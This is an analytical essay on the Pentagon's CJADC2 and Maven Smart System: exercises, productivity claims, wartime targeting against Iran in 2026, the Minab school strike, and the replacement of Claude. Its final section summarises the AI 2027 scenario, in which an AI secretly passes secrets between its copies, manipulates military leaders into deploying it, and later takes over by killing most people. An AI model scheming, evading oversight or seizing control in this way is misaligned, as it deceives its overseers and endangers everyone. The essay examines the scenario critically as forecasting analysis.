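In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2. Software developers use similar terms for a first version that does just enough for real users to start using it. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, reports that the Pentagon's version connected some existing applications and data feeds. The combatant commands and the Joint Staff were using it, although officials did not disclose exactly where.

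The Deputy Secretary of Defense had asked for this version six months earlier. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led GIDE, said combining the data had produced new insights "without having to create any new programs". So the announcement is decent evidence of a short build time, at least for connecting software that headquarters already had.

The first version of CJADC2 only connected existing software and data, so its announcement did not mean that every sensor could now reach every weapon. Nor did it mean that the Pentagon had finished CJADC2 or reached an agreed fraction of it. The coordinating team did not complete its list of 12 functions until eight months later, so nobody could have compared the first version with that list at the time.

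Officials also presented the milestone as a signal to China, which gave them a reason to make it sound impressive. Strohmeyer said it showed that the Pentagon was making "paradigm-shifting changes" at a speed to rival any competitor. His claim may have been true of the software, but "minimum" described the milestone more accurately.

### Scarlet Dragon

The software that became central to CJADC2 developed mostly through exercises at the headquarters of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which is based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and deploys around the world at short notice. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff to make it the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". Its exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, started as a way to practice artillery strikes. General John Cogbill of the corps said in a speech covered by MeriTalk (2024) that software searched surveillance data for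 possible targets, which the corps then passed digitally to a shooter.

The corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. But by 2022, the software was central to how the corps chose and processed targets.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the corps improved its targeting. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, each ending in an exercise where soldiers tried the latest version of the software. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the software and noted what annoyed them. At least 21 companies took part, and the program sometimes gave two of them the same task to see whose approach worked better. Kurilla judged the team by how efficient its targeting had become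 rather than by whether it had met scheduled development milestones, so the team could drop a plan that wasn't working.

Some soldiers at first doubted that AI would be of any use to the artillery. Their skepticism became more useful when they applied it to the accuracy of particular algorithms. When they noticed that changing weather had made an image recognition algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. This is a better sign than a flawless demonstration would be, because it shows that the users could tell when the software was failing.

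Other services and combatant commands joined the exercises in October 2021 and connected their own tools. Space Force operations were added in February 2023, and members of NATO took part later that year. By August 2024, passing a target took less than a minute, C4ISRNet reported. Kurilla had by then moved to Central Command, where he introduced a similar approach with parts of Maven. Much of the spread therefore came from one commander taking the approach from job to job, which may be faster than waiting for a department-wide plan but is hard to repeat deliberately.

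The Scarlet Dragon series was still going in December 2025. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes soldiers, airmen, Marines and company staff testing drones and counter-drone defenses while sharing targeting data through Maven. An Apache helicopter flew in the exercise to test how aircraft could work with ground-based air defenses and share a single picture of the airspace.

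#### Updates and targets per day

The corps reported 62 software updates in ten months, or about one every five days. Pentagon programs usually move far more slowly, so this is good evidence that the working method was fast. It is weaker evidence of how much the software improved, since updates can be major or trivial. Officials also told GAO of a 600 percent improvement in "software efficiency", but GAO's audit does not explain how they measured it.

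During a real operation, the corps's targeting team processed 55 targets a day. Officials believed that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. Probasco reports that Army leaders had an even higher goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour by firing units, including decisions to reject a target.

At a thousand decisions an hour, a single lawyer reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divided the work evenly, and only one person looked at each target, each decision would get 72 seconds. That might be enough to reject a truck that is obviously civilian, but it seems too short to decide whether to strike a building that might have families inside, unless someone had done most of the work beforehand.

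The corps had reached 55 targets a day, and its officials hoped to reach 5,000. AI has improved enormously since they said this, so the software may well be able to handle that number now. It is harder to say how many of those 5,000 targets people would examine with any care.

### The 20 people and the 2,000

The most widely repeated result of Scarlet Dragon is that 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's original comparison, made in August 2024, was narrower. Probasco wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which handled targets that needed a quick response. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

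Probasco's paper gives no source or data for the comparison. It draws on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on a visit to one development exercise. This was a reasonable way to study the paper's subject, which was how the corps had developed the software. Probasco wrote that details of the system and its use were not appropriate to publish because it was still in operation, but without them outsiders cannot check the figure.

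The claim became stronger and its date less clear as others repeated it. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that the work had "required" 2,000 people in 2003, which goes further than saying that a cell benefited from them. They dated the achievement to 2022 and credited the analysis to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but cited only the 2024 paper. CSIS, which quoted the original passage in full, connected it to exercises in 2023 and 2024 and called it the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity. The date matters because the corps was deployed in Europe for much of 2022, and work during a deployment differs from work in an exercise.

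The comparison also doesn't define "performance", which could mean the number of targets per day, the time per target, the share of correct identifications or some mixture of these. A team can easily match another's speed if it accepts more mistakes.

The two numbers also may not count the same kind of people. The 2,000 may be close to the entire staff of an air operations center, most of whom worked on other things, while the 20 are the members of one cell. The corps's cell also had help from people outside it, including intelligence analysts, the engineers who maintained the software and the staff of at least 21 companies. If the 2003 figure includes supporting staff but the 2020s figure does not, the comparison exaggerates the reduction in staff.

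Satellites, communications and precision weapons also improved over those two decades, and some of the savings surely came from those improvements rather than from Maven. And the 2003 cell was fighting a war, with aircraft in the air and an enemy trying to hide.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software eliminated all of the gathering, the same analyst could do about 33 times as much analysis, which is a third of the hundredfold gain implied by the figures of 20 and 2,000. This comparison is very rough because Cukor's percentages were more a figure of speech than a measurement.

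The comparison is still some evidence of large savings, since people who had watched the software in use found it believable, and Cukor's remark also suggests large savings. But using a hundredfold gain as a general multiplier for military planning would be a mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that gains that large are possible in ammunition resupply and air tasking, but much of the data for those tasks is not yet in Maven.

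### The newest tests

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which AI tools helped battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Warrior Maven reported the main claim under the title *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, said all of the team's hypotheses proved true, although the size of the improvement varied.

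The speed is easy to believe, since current AI models can write a plausible plan in seconds, which a person cannot do. But a battle manager also has to check every option the software produces, even if there are 30. A fair test would compare how long people with and without the software take to reach a decision they are willing to act on, and how often that decision is sound. Ohlund's statement that every hypothesis held is not very reassuring on this point, because experiments hard enough to be useful usually prove the experimenters wrong about something.

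The Army's newest effort, Next Generation Command and Control, is meant to replace many separate command programs with shared data and applications. After the trial at Capstone 5, the Army hired a team of companies, led by the defense company Anduril and including Palantir and Microsoft, to build a prototype for a full division.

In September 2025 an internal Army memorandum rated an early version of this prototype as "very high risk". According to press reports that October, it warned that the Army could not control who saw which data or monitor what users did. Army officials replied that the review had helped them identify and deal with the weaknesses, and Anduril said the memorandum described an outdated version.

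The Army's reply is plausible, since security reviews of prototypes are meant to find such problems. But the episode also shows why a prototype's build time can mislead. A system that lets every user see everything is much quicker to build than one that enforces classification levels and release tags, so some of the prototype's early speed may have come from leaving that work for later. The Army continued the effort, with contracts for command applications in October 2026.

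### How much the tests can show

The December 2019 demonstration showed that the F-22 and the F-35 could exchange data. Engineers had built the ground rig in a few months, but three years later the tanker relay was still not ready. A motivated team can make a temporary connection quickly, but it takes much longer to make one that works on every aircraft, in bad weather, with ordinary crews and no engineers nearby.

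A script also makes the task easier. The participants in the second ABMS event knew roughly what kind of attack to expect, and the organizers knew which objects were the targets. In a war, much of the time goes into working out what is happening and whether a report is true. The 2020 script included satellite jamming, but the outages Roper's team struggled with had ordinary causes such as weather. An enemy would look for the most important links and attack them at the worst moment. The Army's time of 20 seconds depended on a good network, so jamming would presumably have lengthened it.

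The sponsors also evaluated most of these tests themselves. Roper reported on ABMS, Army leaders on Project Convergence, and Ohlund on the Air Force's AI experiments. These officials had budgets to defend, and they chose which numbers to publish. This doesn't make the results false, and Roper was unusually frank about what had failed.

DOT&E is independent of these sponsors, but staff cuts have limited its capacity to oversee testing, according to a June 2026 GAO report summarized by Legis1. DOT&E had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list in 2025, and its staff worried that equipment with unresolved problems might reach troops. The cuts come at a bad time because companies can now change military software every few days.

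The evidence from GIDE and Scarlet Dragon had the same weakness, since their best-known figures also came from the organizations involved or from interviews with them. What people did afterwards is better evidence. Central Command kept the tools it had tried, other commands adopted some of them, and the corps used Maven in real operations. US forces then used the software heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. Headquarters staff with urgent work would probably not keep using software that slowed them down. Their continued use doesn't prove that the software is accurate, because people can also grow attached to a tool that produces wrong answers quickly and presents them as certain.

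These two series succeeded at a task that mostly involved connecting existing data and applications for staff at headquarters that already had computers and networks. It did not require installing equipment on hundreds of aircraft. Their 90-day cycles also gave them many chances to fix problems, while ABMS lost one of its events to a budget cut. Even so, Maven took about two years to get from a poor first test to routine use in one corps, under commanders who badly wanted it to work.

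## Wartime use in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. In the US part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, staff used the Maven Smart System (MSS) on a much larger scale than in any exercise. Central Command, which ran the operation, had used the software since at least 2024. The war therefore tested a tool its users already knew, whereas most demonstrations had tested newly built connections.

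### From a detection to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video automatically, because the military was recording far more than its analysts could watch. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

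MSS, which grew out of the project, puts data from many sources on one map. These can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. At Central Command, MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher in a field. Based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations and CSIS's account, a strike would go roughly like this:

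1. A computer-vision model, trained to recognize objects in images, marks the launcher with a yellow box on the user's screen.
2. An analyst checks whether the label is right.
3. The user selects the launcher as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one and, with a commander's approval, orders the strike.
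5. Drones or other sensors observe the result, and the user assesses the damage in the same interface.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, where "humans were literally moving detections left and right". MSS has largely replaced this manual transfer of data between systems for these users.

Approval usually involves several people, though the demonstrations make it look like another click. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. MSS also can't provide the final connection to the shooter, since a pilot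 still needs a radio that can receive the order.

### What language models add

Computer-vision models find objects in images, while large language models mostly work with text. Users can ask MSS questions in ordinary English, and it can search and summarize intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An analyst might, for example, ask which launchers moved at night in the past week instead of opening each launcher's record.

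A new MSS feature tracks the rules on releasing intelligence to foreign partners, processes requests and sends partners the material they are allowed to see. A language model helps users search the rules. This could save a lot of time on paperwork.

An anonymous official at the agency said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times faster. CSIS takes the claim from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and doesn't say how the gains were measured. They presumably apply only to finding and processing targets.

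Accounts differ on whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, itself picked targets in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a New York Times story, republished by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude "does not directly create targets". The Washington Post attributes the suggestions, coordinates and priorities to Maven as a whole. Most likely, Maven combined many sources into a ranked list and Claude handled the documents. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's role similarly.

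### The first 38 days

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command had struck 5,500 by March 11, and the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, as Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The table gives approximate averages based on those totals.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
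| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 11 days | 4,500 | 410 |
| Last 26 days | 7,500 | 290 |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 340 |

*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a slightly higher CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day once the campaign had settled down after three weeks. By either estimate, the first day was by far the busiest. One would expect this from a campaign that started with a long list of prepared targets, although commanders may also have slowed down because they had fewer worthwhile targets left.

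The Pentagon also disclosed that its staff's unclassified use of MSS rose by 38 percent from one month to the next and their classified use by 89 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Their peak daily use of generative AI rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached roughly 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

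Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user, such as someone writing code with AI, might get through 250,000 tokens a day. Twenty billion tokens would be enough for 80,000 such users, which is also CSIS's estimate of how many people have access to MSS. Those people are unlikely to have all been heavy users. Software agents that carry out tasks on their own can use far more tokens than a person asking questions, so a smaller group probably accounted for much of the total.

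These figures are good evidence that staff turned to the software under pressure, but they are a poor measure of what it achieved, because a model uses tokens whether or not its answer is helpful. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war. The figures also show that computing power is a practical limit. Stanley said his biggest fear was "not the adversary at this point" but whether the department could supply enough of it.

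### Testing the tenfold claim

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS but gives no earlier figure. Central Command also told GAO of a tenfold gain without giving a starting number, and the two claims may have the same origin.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the plan for the first 24 hours listed about 150 targets, not counting Iraqi ground forces and missile sites. The first day in Iran covered six or seven times as many. But most of the bombs US aircraft dropped in 1991 were unguided, and planners often had to send several aircraft against one target. With modern guided bombs, one aircraft can hit several targets in a single flight. These weapons came into wide use long before Maven and probably explain much of the increase.

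The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a harder test for the claim, because US forces already had large numbers of guided weapons. On March 21, the first day of heavy bombing, they and their allies fired about 500 cruise missiles and flew hundreds of strike missions. Several weapons may have hit the same target, but they probably hit several hundred targets in total. If so, the number of targets increased perhaps two- or threefold between 2003 and 2026.

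The gap disappears over a longer period. By the Air Force's count, coalition air forces hit nearly 20,000 aimpoints in about 30 days in 2003, or about 660 a day. An aimpoint is the exact spot a weapon is meant to hit, and a large target can have several. If the average target had two, the 2003 rate would be about 330 targets a day, almost the same as in Iran.

This comparison is rough. Many of the 2003 aimpoints were on Iraqi troops and vehicles, while Epic Fury was mainly an air and missile campaign against a different set of targets. The coalition also had a very large air force in 2003. MSS may have allowed a much smaller staff to produce a similar number of strikes, but strike totals can't show whether it did. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, claims that the United States had never conducted precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.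 That claim is more plausible for the first day than for the whole campaign.

Faster targeting increases the number of strikes only if forces can hit targets faster than staff can approve them. If a staff can approve 3,000 targets a day but its ships and aircraft can hit only 1,000, doubling the staff's speed adds no strikes. On the first day, US forces had weapons in position and an unusually large stock of targets. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and a former US defense official told The Washington Post that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades. Staff added hundreds more in the last weeks before the war.

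MSS did some of this preparatory work, so the credit can't be divided neatly between software and planning. It probably contributed more after the first day, when commanders wanted to strike launchers that had moved or hit surviving sites again. Two people familiar with the system's use told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many targets staff found after the war began and how long each one took. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on Maven's performance.

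### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, though some other estimates are lower. A preliminary US inquiry found that the United States was responsible.

The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post analyzed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The building was still on a US target list, and one person familiar with the strike said the military had identified it as a factory.

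At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the tool was not linked to the military's official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who relied on that database.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO reported long-standing problems with the system in 2020. At Minab, linking a note to a record would have mattered most, long before anyone had to choose an aircraft. MSS could show well over a hundred data sources on one map, but that was little help if staff trusted an official record that nobody had corrected.

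People could still have caught the error, because intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against recent imagery. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that data on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

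AI's part in selecting the school is less clear. Klare, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But the former defense official who spoke to The Washington Post would have been surprised if the site had not already been on an older list, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

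Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but someone would have had to run such a check, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer-vision review of the site.

The evidence for old data and inadequate review is much stronger than the evidence for an AI error. The United States also made deadly targeting mistakes before it had these tools. In Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). RUSI suggests that cuts to the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm probably made the failure at Minab worse.

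The software may still have contributed. If MSS helps a headquarters prepare targets faster than analysts can recheck them, it adds to the pressure to skip that step. One person familiar with the targeting process told The Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for keeping the records current.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software within months of the strike. MSS can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and staff have more open-source information about civilian activity nearby. MSS still can't correct the official databases itself. This is a sensible limit on what an AI system may change, but errors in old records remain until a person fixes them.

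Lessons from the strike were slow to reach commanders. Damage assessment normally has three stages, and analysts finished the first two within a week. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. They also said Central Command had "locked down" interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

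In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the investigation into the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon would not publish them until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. Much of the public account of the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may want to protect their own offices or programs.

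Stanley may be right that people and machines can reduce mistakes by checking each other, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths in Shabibi's title doesn't prove that AI caused it, since the number and location of strikes also affect the toll. Still, those who say the software saves lives need to show that it does, and they have not published the error rates that would settle the question.

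### Applications built during the war

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, used MSS for logistics. When the war started, its leaders moved data scientists and engineers from another building onto the floor of its operations center. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told DefenseScoop that the team built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. He asked for a basic working version of each tool within 24 hours, which the team would then improve using feedback from the staff (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

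One tool read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that might affect the command's work, such as cables about changes to the permissions US aircraft need to fly over other countries. Another summarized the past day's movements, including how many were late. Samuelson said the commander could get this summary in about 15 seconds, whereas a team of four or five people used to need hours to prepare it.

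This is some of the clearest evidence of short build times in the history of CJADC2, though it comes from the official responsible for the project. Only some of the prototypes are still in use, which is normal for software built in a day. The team could work so fast because it had already put data on aircraft and cargo into MSS, had permission to use it and sat next to the people with the problem.

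Transportation Command's tools did not solve the supply problems of individual units. A paper by Rodrigues, one of several student papers summarized on Air University's *Epic Fury* page, found that the war had exposed bottlenecks, including delays in moving spare parts. Rodrigues wants the Air Force to build supply data into the work of its air operations centers, so that commanders don't plan more strikes than their logistics can support. This problem is similar to the gap in routine data that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identified.

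### Improvised air and missile defense

US forces also had to defend themselves against Iranian missiles and drones. After the war began, the Air Force's headquarters staff asked researchers how to make "ad-hoc" efforts to integrate command and control for air and missile defense a permanent part of Air Force and joint systems. The request implies that some of the wartime connections were useful and that nobody had built them in beforehand.

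Papers on Air University's page suggest why this was harder than offensive targeting. One describes counter-drone kits that teams deployed in the first hours of the operation. The kits worked, but the teams ran into divided legal authority and a process that approves defenses one installation at a time. Another, based mainly on the war in Ukraine, concerns the gap between the Air Force centers that control aircraft and the Army centers that coordinate ground fire with them. It recommends sharing a data feed over Link 16 and giving local commanders authority in advance.

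A planner can choose a fixed target weeks before an attack, but defenders may have only minutes to decide whether an object on radar is an enemy drone or a friendly aircraft. They need radios that work together and prior agreement on who may fire. Better software can help them identify the object, but the war left the Air Force still looking for permanent solutions to the radio and firing-authority problems. The papers are only summaries of student work, so they are better evidence of the Air Force's concerns than of how its defenses performed.

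### One model on the classified networks

The Pentagon was using Claude in this war while trying to get rid of it. MSS runs on classified networks, which few AI models could use. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on such networks, after Palantir announced a partnership with it in November 2024. As a result, MSS's language tools ran on Claude when the war began.

According to CSIS, Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating a July 2025 contract, and the Pentagon wanted it to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Channel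 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* notes that the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

Anthropic challenged the label in court on March 9. Its lawyers cited press reports that the Pentagon had used the company's tools to attack Iran within hours of acting against the company. This shows that an order to remove a model did not immediately end the military's dependence on it.

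Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said connecting a model to classified systems took far more work than putting it on a public cloud, so the department could not simply turn on a few others. Palantir says its software works with many different models. Both claims can be true, because even if an API accepts another model, that model still needs approved computers to run on, security checks, and tests of how it behaves in each tool.

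The Pentagon also worries about losing control of models it has already installed. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* reports that an update crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and increased the administration's fears about who controls the technology. This would be a concern with any supplier, because if a command builds dozens of applications on one model, an update may change how all of them behave.

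According to CSIS, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to provide models on classified networks, but it was unclear which, if any, would become available in MSS. Trump's six-month deadline fell in late August. In October, Toh and Mullins still could not tell whether the Pentagon had adequately replaced Claude. Agreements with three large suppliers were not enough to produce a quick and clear replacement, though the public record doesn't show how much of the delay came from engineering and how much from contracts, the court case or the war itself.

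### Whether Iran could disrupt US networks

MSS needs working links between sensors, data centers and headquarters. The evidence that they kept working against Iran is indirect. Classified use of the software nearly doubled, and US forces kept striking hundreds of targets a day for more than five weeks, which would have been very difficult if Iran had shut down the main networks for long. The United States also attacked Iran's ability to coordinate a response. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets among those struck.

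These figures can't show how hard Iran tried to disrupt the networks, or whether particular units lost contact. Iran did harm US forces; one of the Air University papers refers to a "catastrophic loss of Airmen and assets" during the campaign. Iran apparently could not disrupt US networks enough to stop the strikes, but this doesn't show that the networks are secure against an enemy with better jamming, cyberattacks or long-range missiles. In another of the papers, Womack calls the Air Force's operations centers vulnerable and highly centralized, and recommends moving authority to lower levels so that operations can continue if an enemy knocks out a center.

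The war is therefore strong evidence that a large staff can use a shared platform to find and strike many targets quickly if the data is already available, the networks are working, and people have the authority to approve the strikes. It provides only weak evidence about connections the Pentagon had not already built.

US decisions also made some of the existing connections between US forces less useful. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command increasingly used classification powers to restrict basic information and planning details that the services had previously shared to coordinate operations. One source said the military was effective partly because its services worked well together, and that "siloing us away from each other" would keep them from covering one another's weaknesses.

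## What AGI scenarios assume about command networks

AGI scenarios are dated narrative forecasts of how artificial general intelligence arrives and what follows. In several of them, AI ends up running a military. That is a much larger role than AI had in the war with Iran, where it helped staff prepare strikes that people then approved and carried out. The scenarios give a detailed timeline of the AI's progress but much less detail about how anyone connects it to ships, aircraft and soldiers.

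The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which was written with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which can do the best human programmers' work on AI research faster and more cheaply. In October a committee votes on whether to keep using a newer AI that may be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) arrives in December 2027. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to older models that it can monitor and reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

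### The military passages in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon is buying more AI for cyber operations, data analysis and research in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement slow its integration. The real Pentagon was ahead of this in one respect, since its staff had already used Claude in a war. The scenario barely mentions procurement after its late 2026 section.

In the August 2027 section of *AI 2027*, the President asks whether it is completely safe to integrate the AIs into military command-and-control networks. According to a footnote, the military hasn't yet done this with the latest models, but it has tried older ones in data analysis and surveillance and has many plans for more. The President worries about whether to trust the AIs, but nobody in the scene asks how long the integration would take or which systems would have to change.

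In the race ending, OpenBrain gives its newest AI, Agent-5, more autonomy in November, including in weapons research and cyberattacks. By December military leaders, Cabinet-level officials and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly. Separate copies on extra-secure computers handle classified material, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for these copies to pass secrets to the rest. By mid-2028 it has convinced the military that China is building terrifying weapons. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment across the armed forces and the arms industry.

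The deployment comes about six months after superintelligence, or 15 months after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe what it consists of. A footnote lists "Agent-5 but for command and control" among the new capabilities, because wargames and simulations show it to be "by far the best strategist the US has". Winning wargames is evidence of skill at planning, but they don't explain in the footnote how orders would reach the forces.

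### Four degrees of connection

When people talk about AI "running the military", they can mean at least four different things.

| What the AI does | What this requires of a network | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advises leaders | A secure computer, and the documents leaders choose to show it | Who may consult it, and which secrets it may see |
| Plans for staffs | Current data from many systems and classification levels, and a place where staff can check and approve drafts | Which offices must release their data |
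| Sends orders to existing forces | Links to and from every unit, in formats its equipment or crew can use, that keep working under jamming | How much authority to give it, including over weapons |
| Runs newly built robots | A common message format from the start, and either a link to a data center or enough AI on board | What to build, and whether to arm it |

Much of the disagreement about how soon militaries will have advanced AI comes from mixing up an AI adviser with a full command network. People who expect military AI within weeks of a breakthrough may be thinking of the adviser, while people who expect it to take decades may be thinking of the radios on every ship and aircraft, so both could be right.

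An AI that only gives advice needs the least from a network, but it can still gain a great deal of power. By mid-2028 in the race ending, the authorities almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. If a commander approves everything an adviser proposes, the adviser is in charge in practice, and this requires no new data links. Its decisions would still reach the forces only as fast as the existing system could carry them. Agent-5 could choose the targets for an air campaign, but the squadrons would still get their orders twelve hours before the flying day.

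Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way around incompatible equipment, though they apply it to factories. Agent-5 manages construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them exactly what to do. People understand plain language, so no engineer has to write an adapter for each of them. An AI might direct soldiers the same way, probably sooner than anyone could replace their radios. But an enemy can jam a soldier's phone or use its signal to locate the soldier, a risk that construction workers rarely face.

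### New robots instead of old forces

In both endings, the AI's physical power comes mostly from machines that do not exist yet. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and governments waive the usual rules. In the race ending, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and by 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones, new missiles and new interceptors. Weapons come sooner in the slowdown ending. Robot design starts in February 2028, and by May, a month after superintelligence, many of the new machines are drones and missiles, with the Pentagon getting first priority.

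Designing a whole fleet from scratch avoids many of the problems in the Pentagon's networks. Every machine can have the same data link, so nobody has to build a translator like the one for the F-22 and the F-35. The fleet still depends on communications. According to a footnote in the slowdown ending, the robots are smarter than humans when they have an internet connection, because large AIs in data centers can control them. Without one, they rely on smaller AIs in their bodies, which are good enough for most simple jobs. The race ending also includes small attack drones that need no signal.

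For new robots, the delay comes from manufacturing rather than networking. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of US car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that ratio, making a million a month would take the entire US car industry's capacity. They acknowledge that the conversion would be faster than any in the past, but argue that it is plausible because superintelligences would guide every worker and chase every supplier. They also cite a claim that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about a tenth of the usual time, but say they take it "with a massive grain of salt".

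In the race branch of AI 2027, the AI takes over in mid-2030 by releasing biological weapons that kill most people and using drones to kill the survivors. The takeover hardly involves existing military forces, so slow work on the Army's and Navy's networks would not prevent it. Slow work would matter more in December 2027, when Agent-5 considers an open coup too risky, partly because people could probably still "pull the plug". Humans also still lead in physical capabilities at that point, including nuclear weapons. An AI that could already send orders to existing forces would have less reason to wait.

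### Later revisions to the dates

According to a November 2025 note on the *AI 2027* website, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025, they pushed back their median forecast for the superhuman coder by a year and a half.

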